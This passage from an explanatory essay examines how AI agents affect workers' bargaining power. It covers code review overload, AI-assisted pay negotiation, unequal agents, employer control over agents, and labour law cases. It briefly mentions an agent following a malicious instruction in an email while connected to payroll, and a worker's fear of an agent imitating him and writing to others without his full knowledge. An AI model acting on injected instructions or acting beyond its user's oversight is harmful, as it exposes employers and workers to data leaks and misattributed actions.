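Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. People increasingly approved changes without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed or repaired stayed flat, so those measures showed no decline in quality. These measures may not capture slower damage, such as a program that nobody on the team understands any more.

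He and colleagues regard this company as a favourable case, because it paid for the tools without limits and its staff were keen on AI. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and they knew which metric management was tracking. With stricter controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the estimated gain falls from double to about 1.5 times.

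The study contains no data on pay, but the slow growth is mildly encouraging for the developers' bargaining position. If the gain takes months of practice, a company can't get the same output by giving the tools to a newcomer, and an experienced user can take her skill to another employer. Models also improved during this period, but that probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because much of it remains after the study controls for calendar month.

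Other reviewers report similar pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers blame the number, size and poor quality of AI-assisted changes, and authors who don't look after them. They describe fatigue and say they rush or skip reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing didn't find it easier to keep up. Most respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also had more to review, and newcomers were sending them low-effort, AI-written changes. The workers in the Stanford survey wanted to hand over tasks to gain time for more valuable work, and most of them probably didn't mean reading twice as many pull requests.

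### Leverage or blame

If people mostly direct and review agents, as Bosworth expects, their bargaining position depends on whether the company can go ahead when one of them refuses. Suppose the company may not release payments until a trained accountant has checked them, and the bookkeeper is the only one it has. Then a, the agent's value without her, might fall from 30 to 10, and her pay would rise from 70 to 80. If anyone in the office may click "approve", a stays at 30 and her pay at 70. Her name still goes into the log, so she can be blamed for a wrong payment without having gained anything.

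Time also limits a reviewer's control. If the number of changes doubles and her hours stay the same, a reviewer who had 30 minutes for each change now has 15. She still has the formal right to reject a change, but she is less likely to find a reason to, and approval fatigue makes this worse. A policy researcher in Shenzhen, identified by the pseudonym He Yu, told China Youth Daily that an AI system cannot take responsibility, so the individual carries the risk if something goes wrong. He was worried about an agent imitating him and writing to others when he couldn't follow everything it did.

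Supervising agents therefore gives a worker leverage if it takes scarce expertise, she has time to do it properly, and she can refuse without being punished for slowing things down. The reviewers in these studies often lacked the time. None of the studies measured whether employers paid them more or disciplined them for agents' mistakes, so it is only a plausible guess that many of them got more blame than leverage.

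### Agents that bargain for people

A worker could also use an agent in the pay negotiation itself. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how people bargain with AI help by having 243 participants play three games in groups of three. Each player started with coloured chips, and each colour had a different, private value for each player. On every turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined. After nine turns, the players kept what they had gained.

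Players could always act on their own or use an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which helped in a different way in each game:

- The Advisor recommended a move, and the player could change it.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had planned.
- The Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

In an earlier study with the same rules and pay, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the possible gains. Groups with access to the Delegate did 8.4 percentage points better. The Coach added 2.6 points and the Advisor 0.6, both too little to distinguish from chance. The Delegate result is also uncertain. If the Delegate made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 3.4% of the time, or 10% after correcting for three comparisons.

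Participants still preferred the Advisor, perhaps because it left the decision to them. About half of the Delegate's advantage went to people who didn't use it, because its users made them better offers.

This is encouraging for trade, but it is weak evidence about wages. The Delegate did well by finding exchanges that made both sides better off, whereas a raise of €1,000 costs the employer €1,000. An agent could find similar exchanges in other parts of a contract. If working from home one day a week is worth €5,000 a year to the bookkeeper and costs the company €1,000, both gain if she accepts a raise €3,000 smaller in return. But the participants were strangers who met for an hour, while she has to keep working with her manager.

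A better negotiator also can't change what each side would do without an agreement. With a = 30 and u = 40, raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the bookkeeper's pay from 70 to 76. Taking her know-how with her in a portable agent would raise it to 80. An agent might help her more by searching for other jobs, since a good offer would raise u.

### Unequal agents

Everyone in the chip games had access to the same model, but in real pay talks the company's agent may be much better than the employee's. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways access can be unequal. Some people have no agent, some have a worse one, and some have fewer. A worse agent may be less intelligent, slower, less reliable, connected to fewer tools, or too polite for a negotiation.

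In the tests cited, a sophisticated company agent consistently got better deals out of a weaker consumer agent. Those tests concern buying and selling, so they are indirect evidence about pay. An employee might also refuse to let an agent speak for her, or walk away from an offer that a simple shopping agent would accept.

Employers have more reason than employees to buy a good negotiating agent. If an agent saves a company with 1,000 employees €500 a year on each contract, it is worth €500,000 a year. No single employee would pay more than €500 a year for an agent that cancels out that saving. The company's agent could also learn from all of its negotiations, while an employee may negotiate only once every few years. A union could narrow the gap by paying for one good agent for all its members and pooling what they learn about pay.

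Sharp and colleagues also see ways agents could make people more equal. Falling prices may bring everyone an agent that is good enough for most purposes, and some studies found that AI assistants helped less experienced staff the most. They doubt that this second effect will last if agents take over whole workflows instead of assisting. Access alone isn't enough, because two people can get quite different results from the same agent. For example, someone who has never seen a colleague's contract may not know what to ask for.

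### The employer's case for central control

Employers have good reasons to restrict which agents staff bring to work. A portable agent could carry clients' data to a competitor, or follow a malicious instruction in an email while it is connected to the payroll system. The company would have to answer to its customers for an agent whose settings it had never seen. If the company runs all agents itself, it can set the same limits for everyone, keep the logs in one place and cut off access when somebody leaves.

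A dispute in Beijing shows both the concern and a poor response to it. In July 2024, an employee in an insurance company's legal department uploaded a table of audit issues to an outside AI service to speed up a presentation. The company dismissed her a month later for leaking secrets. According to City News Service's *Worker Fired for Using AI at Work Wins 46,000 Yuan*, her superiors had recommended the tool several times. The company had never banned such tools or trained staff to use them, and it couldn't prove that the table was confidential or that the upload had caused any loss. The court ordered the company to keep employing her and to pay her more than 46,000 yuan.

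In 每经网's *“员工用AI办公被解雇”是一个值得警惕的信号* (2026), Du Hengfeng discusses the case of an employee dismissed for using AI at work. He considers the employer's worry reasonable because AI services often keep what users upload and train on it. He wants companies to choose the tools centrally and tell staff in advance which files they may upload. He says staff hide their use of AI because they fear that the employer will notice they have time to spare and give them more work or replace them. He argues that dismissals make them hide it better, which leaves the company unable to manage the risk.

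Security is a strong reason to let the employer control permissions and logs, but a much weaker reason to let it use those logs to train a worker's replacement, because a company can keep records for investigating accidents without using them for anything else. Collecting logs centrally also creates a risk, as Meta found when its staff could read each other's private conversations.

As a compromise, the company could keep the data, passwords and logs while the worker keeps her general methods. In Hou's article, law professor Zhang Linghan draws a similar line between work data, which a company may own, and the abilities someone builds up over years. "Check the bank details by phone before a first payment" is clearly a method, but "Acme pays within a week if you ring Petra in accounts" is also information about a client. Many of the bookkeeper's most valuable notes are probably both.

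### Agreements and laws

One employee's refusal hardly affects what an agent learns, so collective agreements are a natural remedy. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes several from the American media. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and can't require writers to use AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated consent and payment for digital copies of performers. Some agreements negotiated by the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, protect its members' work and require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism.

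The writers' agreement stops studios from paying less for a given script when their fallback improves, but it can't make them commission as many scripts as before. These unions also had an unusual advantage, since a studio can't easily replace a famous actor. Bookkeepers have less bargaining power, and many have no union. Eurofound, an EU agency, has documented agreements on AI in several industries in Europe, but coverage is uneven.

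Consultation rights give workers information and a chance to object, but usually no veto. Spain's 2021 Riders Law entitles worker representatives to know the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions and employment. The EU's Platform Work Directive adds rules on data, human oversight and the review of decisions, but only for platforms such as delivery apps. With such rights, Meta's staff could have asked, before the software was on their computers, who would be able to open the recordings. There is hardly any evidence yet that these laws have changed anyone's pay.

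California's 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone protects employees only from being dismissed without a person considering the decision. It has had little time to show results. A manager who reads the system's recommendation and agrees with it can still dismiss an employee, and approval fatigue could affect managers too. The law also doesn't apply when an employer keeps an employee but offers her lower pay.

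Ordinary dismissal law protected a worker in one case involving AI. ITWeb reports that an employer in Hangzhou cited disruption from AI and offered a quality assurance supervisor a lesser post at 40% less pay. In 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled his dismissal unlawful. In effect, the ruling made it more expensive for employers to replace workers with AI, which strengthens the position of employees who still have their jobs. It may also make companies more hesitant to hire people whose work an agent could soon do.
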